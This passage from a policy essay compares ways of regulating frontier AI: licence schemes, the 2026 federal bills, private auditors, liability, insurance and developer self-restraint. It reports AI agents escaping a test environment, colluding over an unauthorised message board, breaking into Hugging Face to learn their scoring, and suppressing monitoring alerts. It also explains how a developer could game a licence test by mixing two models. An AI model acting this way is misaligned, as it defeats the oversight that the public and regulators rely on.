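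Removing officials' discretion can also make regulation less effective. In a later experiment in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of inspections at some factories but had the regulator choose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. They estimated that inspections the regulator targeted itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, because its staff had a good idea of which factories polluted most. Fixed rules therefore make most sense where officials are under heavy pressure or have little useful knowledge that couldn't be written into a rule.

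### Making developers prove their case

Holt has to show that a model is dangerous while its developer holds most of the evidence. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) puts the burden of proof on the developer instead. A developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence limits the developer's earnings according to how its model performs on a test. The regulator sets the terms so that developers expect to profit if their models comply with the rules and to lose money if they don't.

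Suppose a model must refuse more than 95% of dangerous requests to qualify for a licence, and the entry fee is $95 million. The licence lets the developer earn $100 million if the model refuses one dangerous request chosen at random, and nothing if it doesn't. A developer whose model refuses 98% of such requests can expect to earn $98 million, a profit of $3 million. One whose model refuses only 90% can expect to earn $90 million, a loss of $5 million, so it should stay out. The regulator doesn't need to know either model's refusal rate, because each developer knows its own and can decide whether to enter. A practical scheme would test each model on many requests, so that a good developer wouldn't risk $95 million on a single answer.

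Singh and colleagues also show how a developer could get around such a scheme. Suppose the rule is a checklist that requires a model to refuse more than 90% of hacking requests and more than 90% of bioweapon requests. A developer with two models that each fail a different requirement could pass by sending each user to one of them at random.

| | Hacking requests refused | Bioweapon requests refused | Meets the rule |
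|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 84% | No |
| Model B | 84% | 100% | No |
| Half of users sent to each | 92% | 92% | Yes |

The mixture passes although neither model has improved, and a regulator who sees only the answers can't tell that there are two models. Changing the licence terms can't solve this. Under any licence, the mixture's expected earnings are the average of A's and B's, so terms that prevent both A and B from recovering the fee also prevent the mixture from recovering it. But those terms would also shut out an honest developer whose single model refuses 92% of both kinds of request.

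Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme can exclude every failing model and admit all others only if any random mixture of failing models also fails. (They also require that the set of failing results include its boundary.) A rule based on a single average score meets this condition, but it would pass Model A with 92% even though the model answers 16% of bioweapon requests. The regulator has to choose between a rule that developers can game, one that excludes some safe models, and one that misses a serious weakness.

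A regulator with legal access to the developer's systems could test A and B separately. The scheme therefore reduces how much officials need to know, but they still need strong legal powers. It also assumes that a developer cares mainly about revenue from customers. A company that wanted a dangerous model for its own research could decline the licence and keep using the model internally.

### Protected money, careers and records

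An official may also hesitate because a committee chair controls next year's budget. Congress tried to prevent this in 2010 by letting the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap, without a yearly vote. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director, appointed by President Trump, requested no money for the following quarter, and that summer Congress cut the cap by almost half. Protected funding can shield an agency from a hostile committee, but not from a director who opposes its work or a majority in Congress determined to cut its funding.

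Fees from industry are another option. A levy of 0.1% on $50 billion of developers' revenue would raise $50 million a year, five times the annual budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre. American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, in return for deadlines on its reviews. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. An AI law could impose the fee without setting review deadlines.

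Cooling-off periods, which make officials wait before they work for a company they regulated, reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but they also deter experts who can't afford to wait. The evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of a job makes officials more lenient. Patent examiners favoured their future employers, but Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement. Lawyers can advertise their skill by winning cases, and AI testers can do the same by finding flaws, so a short ban on working for developers they have judged seems wiser than a long ban on working in the industry.

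Contact registers are cheaper. A company that privately lobbies officials at the Federal Communications Commission about a pending rule must usually file a summary within two business days, so competitors and critics can reply. A register would show that Holt met the developer's safety team three times a week, which might prompt her to hear from someone else. But it works only if the summaries are honest and someone has time to read them.

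Whistleblowers can reveal what a register leaves out. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied how large corporate frauds came to light in the United States. Employees exposed 41% of cases in health care, where the law often rewards people who report fraud against the government, and 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that money encourages reporting, in addition to protection from dismissal. If one office ignores an AI whistleblower's warning, the whistleblower also needs somewhere else to take it, such as a congressional committee or a state attorney general.

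### Citizens chosen by lot

Testers can estimate how often an AI model breaks into a network, but they have no special authority on how much risk the public should accept in exchange for better medicine. A citizens' assembly gives non-technical questions like this one to ordinary people. Organisers choose the members by lot, adjusting the selection to match the population. The members hear from experts, discuss the subject for several days and make recommendations. Lobbyists can't cultivate them for years beforehand, and the members have no campaigns to fund.

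Ireland used a citizens' assembly to consider abortion, which its politicians had avoided for decades. In 2017 most of the assembly's 99 members recommended a much more liberal law, and the following year 66% of voters supported removing the constitutional ban.

Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) reported on two citizens' juries about AI in England, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors considered systems that were more accurate but couldn't explain their decisions. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors to patients, they generally preferred accuracy. For hiring and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. This is more useful than a poll showing that people want AI to be both accurate and explainable. But 36 people are a small sample, and the jurors considered systems much narrower than frontier models.

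People who agree to join a citizens' assembly are unusual. Britain's climate assembly sent invitations to 30,000 addresses in 2019, and fewer than 6% replied. Organisers can balance members by age and education but not easily by interest in politics. They also choose the question and the experts, so a company or foundation that wanted to influence an assembly would concentrate on the organisers.

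Assemblies also need to meet before the decisions they are meant to inform. In early 2024, Belgium convened 60 residents to discuss AI, after negotiators had settled the EU's AI Act. An American assembly would be too slow to help Holt with one release, but it could advise Congress on what counts as an unacceptable risk. The law could require a published reply to each recommendation.

### The November proposals

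The federal bills of late 2026 include several of these designs. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The Act would provide for a Senate-confirmed head, government-assigned evaluators, and orders requiring developers to correct problems.

On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The outline includes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties, and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A fuller discussion draft followed in early December. The table relies partly on the comparison by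 Hashim and colleagues.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Home of the regulator | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations that the government assigns | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Yes |
| Government can block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes |
| States can pass stricter laws | Yes | Yes |

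Neither bill separates promotion from oversight well, because both leave the regulator in a department that promotes business. A commerce secretary who had just announced a developer's new investment might have to stop that developer's model a month later. An agency outside the department would avoid that conflict, though it would take longer to set up.

The FRONTIER Act has improved most on the choice of evaluator. July's version would license competing evaluators and let the government revoke a licence if an evaluator's work proved poor, according to Fathom, which advocates private verification and welcomed that version. Competition can encourage better tests, but it can also reward leniency if developers choose their own evaluators. Government assignment removes that choice, as it did in the Gujarat experiment. To match that experiment more closely, the government would also have to control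 the fees and repeat some of the tests. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* describes another useful check in July's bill, an annual GAO report on whether the auditors remained independent of the industry.

Corrective orders would also give officials a way to handle moderate problems. An official whose only power is to stop a model may do nothing about such a problem because the remedy is so drastic. Fathom had asked for tools to make companies close gaps earlier. An order to fix a specific flaw within two weeks would be easier for Holt to issue, and for a court to review, than an order to stop the model.

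The SAFE AI Act would use public employees as evaluators, so developers could not switch to another evaluator. They would test models both before a company used them internally and before release. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) separately proposes placing examiners inside AI companies, modeled on the oversight of banks and nuclear plants. It also notes that the Pentagon stations staff in contractors' factories.

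Officials who work inside a company are closer to the evidence, but also to the people they are judging. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had examiners inside large banks before the 2008 crisis, and a review it commissioned in 2009 found that staff were too deferential to the banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. AI evaluators should probably move much sooner, since a lab can change a great deal in two years, but each move wastes some of the knowledge they have built up.

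The SAFE AI Act would rely heavily on officials' judgement. The draft would let the federal testing centre limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, or the resources the company puts into building new models. The centre could also require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues note that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Each developer would have a strong incentive to lobby for a generous limit. Publishing one formula for all developers would make a special favour easier to spot, but to write that formula, the centre would need to know enough about how to measure capabilities.

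The emergency power raises the same difficulty. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that a shutdown law is of little use unless people know what evidence triggers it and have tested the procedure. If a specified event occurred, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, a fixed trigger could require the secretary to decide within 48 hours whether to use the power and to publish the reasons. The secretary would still make the decision but could not quietly avoid making it.

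The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would begin almost at once, but most of the Act would take effect after 18 months. At Z.ai's recent pace, a developer could release about nine models in that time. The delay would let the centre hire and train evaluators, but Congress could require incident reports and protect whistleblowers immediately, since neither would take many new staff.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, another recent bill, would go further and require approval before any release of an advanced model. This would put the burden of proof on the developer. It would also let a captured or vindictive official sell or withhold approval for each release.

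### What can still be insulated from the president

In the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have appointed the centre's director without Senate confirmation, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. The revised bill requires confirmation, so senators could question a nominee in public and reject a crony. Under *Trump v. Slaughter*, however, confirmation would not stop the president from firing the director after an unwelcome report, and the president might be able to install an acting replacement for months.

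Courts remain independent because federal judges serve for life. A law could let the commerce secretary stop a model for 30 days and require a judge's approval to extend the stop. That would protect a developer from a president with a grudge. It would protect the public less if the president shielded a friendly developer, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges usually can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

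Congress can partly get around this by replacing choices with duties. If a statute requires the centre to publish a summary of every evaluation within 60 days, a judge can order it to do so. But a plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury, which a state or a company that had bought the model might do more easily than a worried citizen.

Bodies under Congress are protected differently. The head of the GAO serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. Because of that removal power, the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that this official can't carry out the laws. The GAO could therefore repeat the centre's tests and publish a disagreement, but it could not block a release. It would need its own AI specialists and a clear right to see models and classified results. Because it would also depend on Congress for money, it would be a better check on the president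 than on legislators who fear a super PAC.

State agencies can do more, because they can enforce laws and the president can't fire their staff. Bureau of AI reports that California published recommendations on 18 November for baseline safety standards that the state would set. Both November bills in Congress would allow such standards, so a state could keep testing models if a president closed the federal centre. Congress could later end this protection by pre-empting the state standards. Governors and state legislators also face AI lobbyists, as New York's weakened RAISE Act shows. A state would also need its own testers and computers, because it couldn't count on seeing the NSA's classified results.

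## Oversight that relies less on a central regulator

Even a well-designed agency leaves judgement about frontier AI to a small group of officials. Private overseers, courts, insurers, other governments and the developers themselves could take over part of the work, so that one weak or compromised official would matter less. But each of them still relies on government for a licence, a verdict or a law that makes taking part compulsory.

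### Private overseers with public licences

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) began his case against a central AI regulator with the many groups that would want to capture it, including teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies as well as AI developers. A single regulator with general powers would give them all one place to lobby, perhaps for a rule that a licensed lawyer must review any legal advice from an AI system. Ball thought elected legislators should settle such conflicts.

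He also doubted that Congress would pay for a good regulator. The Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on chips had support from both parties, yet it worked with outdated computers and too little money. Developers might also withhold sensitive information from an agency that could later use it against them.

These are good reasons to distrust a regulator with power over every use of AI. They are weaker reasons to distrust one that only tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, since lawyers and doctors would gain little by lobbying it.

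Ball's alternative works like this:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private overseers that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer may choose one of them. The overseer publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer every year.
3. A certified developer gains protection from tort claims (lawsuits over wrongful harm) when somebody else misuses its models. The protection does not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence.
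4. The overseer can withdraw the protection from a developer that breaks the standards.
5. The commission audits the overseers and can revoke a negligent one's licence. Every developer under that overseer then loses its protection.

A developer will join only if the protection is worth more than it costs, so the plan works best where lawsuits are already a serious threat. If a developer expects to pay $40 million a year in lawsuits over users' misuse and certification costs $15 million, joining saves it $25 million. If courts rarely blame developers for what their users do, it might expect to pay only $5 million and would stay out.

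Much of this comes from *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), which proposed that governments make companies buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the companies under oversight. The government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and private regulators would compete to achieve it cheaply. For frontier models, a government might license only testing firms whose work gives "high confidence" that a model won't help terrorists make biological weapons. A panel of experts would decide what counts as high confidence, so the government would still need experts it could trust.

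California's SB 813 began as a plan much like Ball's. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis from the California Senate Judiciary Committee, notes that Fathom thought only a handful of organisations, including itself, could qualify as overseers.

The early version gave companies more protection than Ball had proposed. Once an overseer had certified a model, nobody could win damages for injuries or property damage it caused unless the harm was intentional. In an example from the committee's staff, a company notices serious faults in its certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have held the company or the developer liable.

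The bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, first reduced this immunity to a presumption of due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. By June 2026 the bill had dropped the presumption and proposed a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The final law does not include the commission.

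Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for overseers that audit AI developers (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers don't have to hire an overseer. If they do, it may charge them a market rate, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. In a lawsuit, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. A developer that volunteers therefore gains little legal protection and risks a bad report, though some customers may insist on an audit.

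Illinois made audits compulsory in July when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

Trade associations had opposed another California auditing bill partly because the network of AI auditors was "virtually non-existent". The Illinois mandate may create that profession, since few people will become AI auditors until somebody has to hire them.

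### What credit-rating agencies did before 2008

A private overseer that depends on developers for income may try to attract them by being lenient. Credit-rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, are a useful test of this danger. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using the grades of a few approved agencies in its rules, and other regulators did the same. A top grade, AAA, made a bond easier for banks and pension funds to hold. By then the agencies had switched from charging the investors who relied on the grades to charging the sellers of the bonds.

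Changing who paid seems to have affected the grades. Moody's started charging bond sellers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did so in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) found that between those years Moody's gave higher grades than Standard & Poor's to the same bonds, and that the gap closed once Standard & Poor's also charged sellers.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling a bundle of mortgages could approach several credit rating agencies and hire the one whose grade it liked. The federal Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had graded AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor forecasts of house prices explain part of this failure. More competition between agencies doesn't seem to have helped. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained customers, the two larger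 ones gave corporate bonds higher grades, and their grades became worse at predicting default.

Licensing did little to prevent this. Congress opened the market to more agencies in 2006 but barred the SEC from regulating how they reached their grades. After the crisis, the SEC let the three largest agencies keep their official status. In 2013 it did suspend part of the registration of Egan-Jones, a small agency known for charging investors, over misstatements in its application.

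Ball foresaw a race to the bottom and relied on the threat of revoking an overseer's licence to stop it. Suppose a lenient overseer saves a developer $20 million a year, and the developer would lose $200 million if the overseer's licence were revoked and its legal protection ended. The developer should avoid that overseer only if the yearly chance of revocation is above 10%. But if most developers have chosen the lenient overseer, revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits at once, and the commission may be afraid to do it.

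The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's false accounts, as evidence that one fraud can destroy an auditor. But that collapse left only four large accounting firms. When one of them, KPMG, admitted in 2005 to helping clients evade tax, prosecutors settled with it, and many observers thought they did so because they were afraid of leaving only three.

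The president would also have influence over a federal licensing commission. Ball wanted Congress and the president each to appoint some of its members, but the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* that Congress can't itself appoint officials who carry out the law. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably fire the members. A state commission would avoid both problems.

Hadfield and Clark expected that private regulators would not compete on quality, because they would lose their licences if they missed the government's targets. That is plausible for car accidents, which are common enough to count, but much less so for catastrophes. A regulator that leaves a 1% yearly chance of disaster has about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years, and one that leaves a 0.2% chance has about a 98% chance. A government could not tell them apart by results, so it would have to judge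 their methods, which takes much of the expertise that the plan was meant to spare it from needing.

Paying overseers for each danger they find would not solve this. In *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of regulatory markets, developers learn to adjust their behaviour to how thoroughly overseers check, which leaves overseers with little reason to invest in better tests. In the model, it works better to pay overseers reliably and withhold the money when they miss a danger they should have found. The government would then need another way to find out what they had missed.

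The most promising remedy is to stop AI developers from choosing and paying their overseers, as Gujarat did with factories and their auditors. Anthropic's own policy framework of June 2026 suggested public or pooled funding for evaluators. California's law allows developers to choose and pay their overseers, as bond issuers did with rating agencies.

### Liability and insurance

Courts can make developers pay for the harm they cause, without licensing developers or testing their models. A developer that faces this liability has a reason to prevent even accidents that no official has thought of.

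Suppose a developer could spend $30 million to isolate its test systems better and cut the chance of a $500 million accident from 10% to 2%. This would reduce expected harm by $40 million (8% of $500 million), so a developer that expects to pay for all the harm will buy the isolation.

Now suppose victims can prove who caused the harm only half the time. The isolation would then reduce the developer's expected payments by only $20 million, so the developer would save money by doing nothing. Courts could restore the incentive by doubling the damages whenever victims win.

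Doubling damages does not work when the loss exceeds everything the company owns. Suppose a $100 million precaution would cut the chance of a $50 billion disaster from 1% to 0.2%, reducing expected harm to the public by $400 million. A company with $5 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so the precaution is worth only $40 million to it. The legal scholar Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof" problem, and it is most severe for the frontier AI catastrophes that people worry about most.

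Compulsory insurance is one answer. If the company had to carry $50 billion of cover, an insurer that understood the precaution could charge the company about $400 million less for taking it. Few companies would buy that much cover voluntarily, because they would be paying for losses that would otherwise fall on strangers.

No insurer would want to provide $50 billion of cover alone. American nuclear law spreads the risk by requiring each power plant to buy about $500 million of private cover. All reactor owners share losses above that, up to a total of roughly $16 billion, and Congress has to decide how to handle anything beyond the total. AI also worries insurers because one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that several large insurers wanted regulators' permission to exclude AI claims from business policies.

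It is also uncertain how much insurers would improve developers' safety. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue (2012) argued that insurers often regulate their customers better than governments do, because they have data and lose money on accidents. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz (2022) replied that insurers often find it cheaper to limit what they cover than to reduce the risk. With few AI disasters to learn from, insurers would probably rely on the same evaluators and company reports as everyone else.

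Ball objects to using lawsuits to hold developers liable for what their users do. He notes that victims receive only about half of the compensation American defendants pay, and the rest goes to lawyers and other costs. Plaintiffs also tend to sue the richest company involved, even if another is more to blame. He compares AI to electricity and telephone networks, whose suppliers don't pay when customers use them to commit crimes. The comparison is imperfect, because a developer can train its model to refuse to help a fraudster, which a power company can't do with electricity.

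### The Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's AI had escaped from an isolated test environment and got in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them.

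California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for a danger to the community as a whole. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security, according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

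OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that deviate from its instructions. In early December the case was less than three weeks old, and Bonta's claims were still allegations.

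The case avoids some of the usual weaknesses of liability. OpenAI has acknowledged that its own AI broke in, so nobody has to prove which developer was responsible. The demand for profits also means the penalty need not depend on adding up each victim's losses. Ball's legal protection would not have covered the break-in, because it applies only to misuse by others. He said the developer should face liability in a very similar case, in which a model escapes from a test and defrauds strangers.

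But Bonta also relies on OpenAI's own publications, including its report in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A developer that published nothing would have given him less to cite. Lawsuits can therefore discourage developers from being open, unless the law requires all of them to disclose such incidents.

Lawsuits can also take a long time. Santa Clara County sued lead paint manufacturers in 2000, and the public nuisance case it pursued with other Californian local governments ended only in 2019, with a $305 million settlement. Fear of being sued may influence developers much sooner, but only if they believe attorneys general will sue and eventually win.

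### Several regulators at once

Bonta could sue without Washington's permission, which is a good argument for having more than one regulator. If a captured federal official ignores a dangerous model, a state attorney general or the European Commission can still act, unless they share the same weakness. Pritzker made the same case when he signed the Illinois law, saying states have a responsibility to protect people if the federal government won't.

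Buyers can also act as a check. California now requires companies seeking state contracts to address risks such as bias and harmful content, StateScoop reports. A large buyer can refuse a model without waiting for a new law. But buyers care most about harm to themselves, and some want fewer safeguards, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

Foreign regulators have a different limitation. The European Commission could force a developer to withdraw a model from Europe, but the developer could keep using it in California, and if the model escaped there, it could still reach European computers.

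The drawbacks of having many regulators depend on how their rules differ. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws because they could fragment regulation, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported the laws but also asked Congress for national requirements. Rules that differ only in strictness are fairly easy to follow, since a developer that meets the strictest one meets them all. Complying is much harder when one state orders a developer to publish a security flaw and another forbids it.

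Repeated audits mainly burden smaller companies. If ten states each required a separate $2 million audit, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on audits, while one with $500 million would spend 4%. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments recognise one another's standards. SB 813 likewise requires California's agency to accept equivalent audits where practicable.

A single shared audit would cut the bill to $2 million, but all ten states would miss whatever that auditor missed. A sensible compromise would be for states to accept the shared audit but repeat a few of its tests themselves.

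Mistaken refusals also become more common as more authorities can block a model. If five regulators each block a safe model 5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, at least one will block it about 23% of the time. It therefore makes sense to let many authorities investigate and sue, but to let only a few block a release.

### Developers restraining themselves

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model does what people intend). The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

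The direct benefit may be small. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and its competitors have not stopped.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable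 and is easy to game. If so, a developer could stay under the agreed limit while its models became more dangerous.

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whether or not competitors also paused. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety on 18 November cited that decision and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

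The delay announced 12 days later is evidence that Anthropic will still give something up when no law requires it. But the critics' main objection still applies, because a company that decides for itself when to pause can also decide not to. OpenAI's proposal might bind the whole industry if everyone agreed, but until then it commits OpenAI to very little.

Competition makes restraint more expensive. Suppose a six-week pause costs a developer $200 million when its nearest rival is a year behind, because most customers will wait. If the rival is only a month behind, the developer may lose its lead and $2 billion of business. Developers under this pressure will probably still take precautions that also protect themselves, such as guarding their models against theft, but they probably won't accept costly pauses unless rivals have to pause too and outsiders can check that they have.

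Developers would need the government's help to make a safety agreement with each other. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and Ball warns that even sharing safety information could attract an investigation. Congress could exempt a safety agreement, give evaluators access to check compliance and penalise developers that break it. The agreement would then depend on government almost as much as ordinary regulation does.

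| Arrangement | Knowledge government needs | Honesty government needs | Speed government needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private overseers | High, to judge the overseers' methods | High, to revoke the licence of an overseer the industry likes | Moderate, because overseers handle new models but officials must remove bad overseers |
| Liability | Moderate, because courts judge evidence after the harm | High among judges, and attorneys general must be willing to sue powerful companies | Low before an accident, but long delays weaken deterrence |
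| Compulsory insurance | Moderate, to set the amount of cover and check that insurers can pay | Moderate, to resist pressure for a low requirement | Low, because insurers can change their prices without a new law |
| Several regulators | High in at least one of them | Lower for each one, if they don't share the same weakness | High in at least one of them |
| Voluntary self-restraint | Low | Low | Low |
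| Self-restraint that government enforces | High, to measure capabilities and check compliance | High, to penalise favoured companies | High, to update the limits as models improve |
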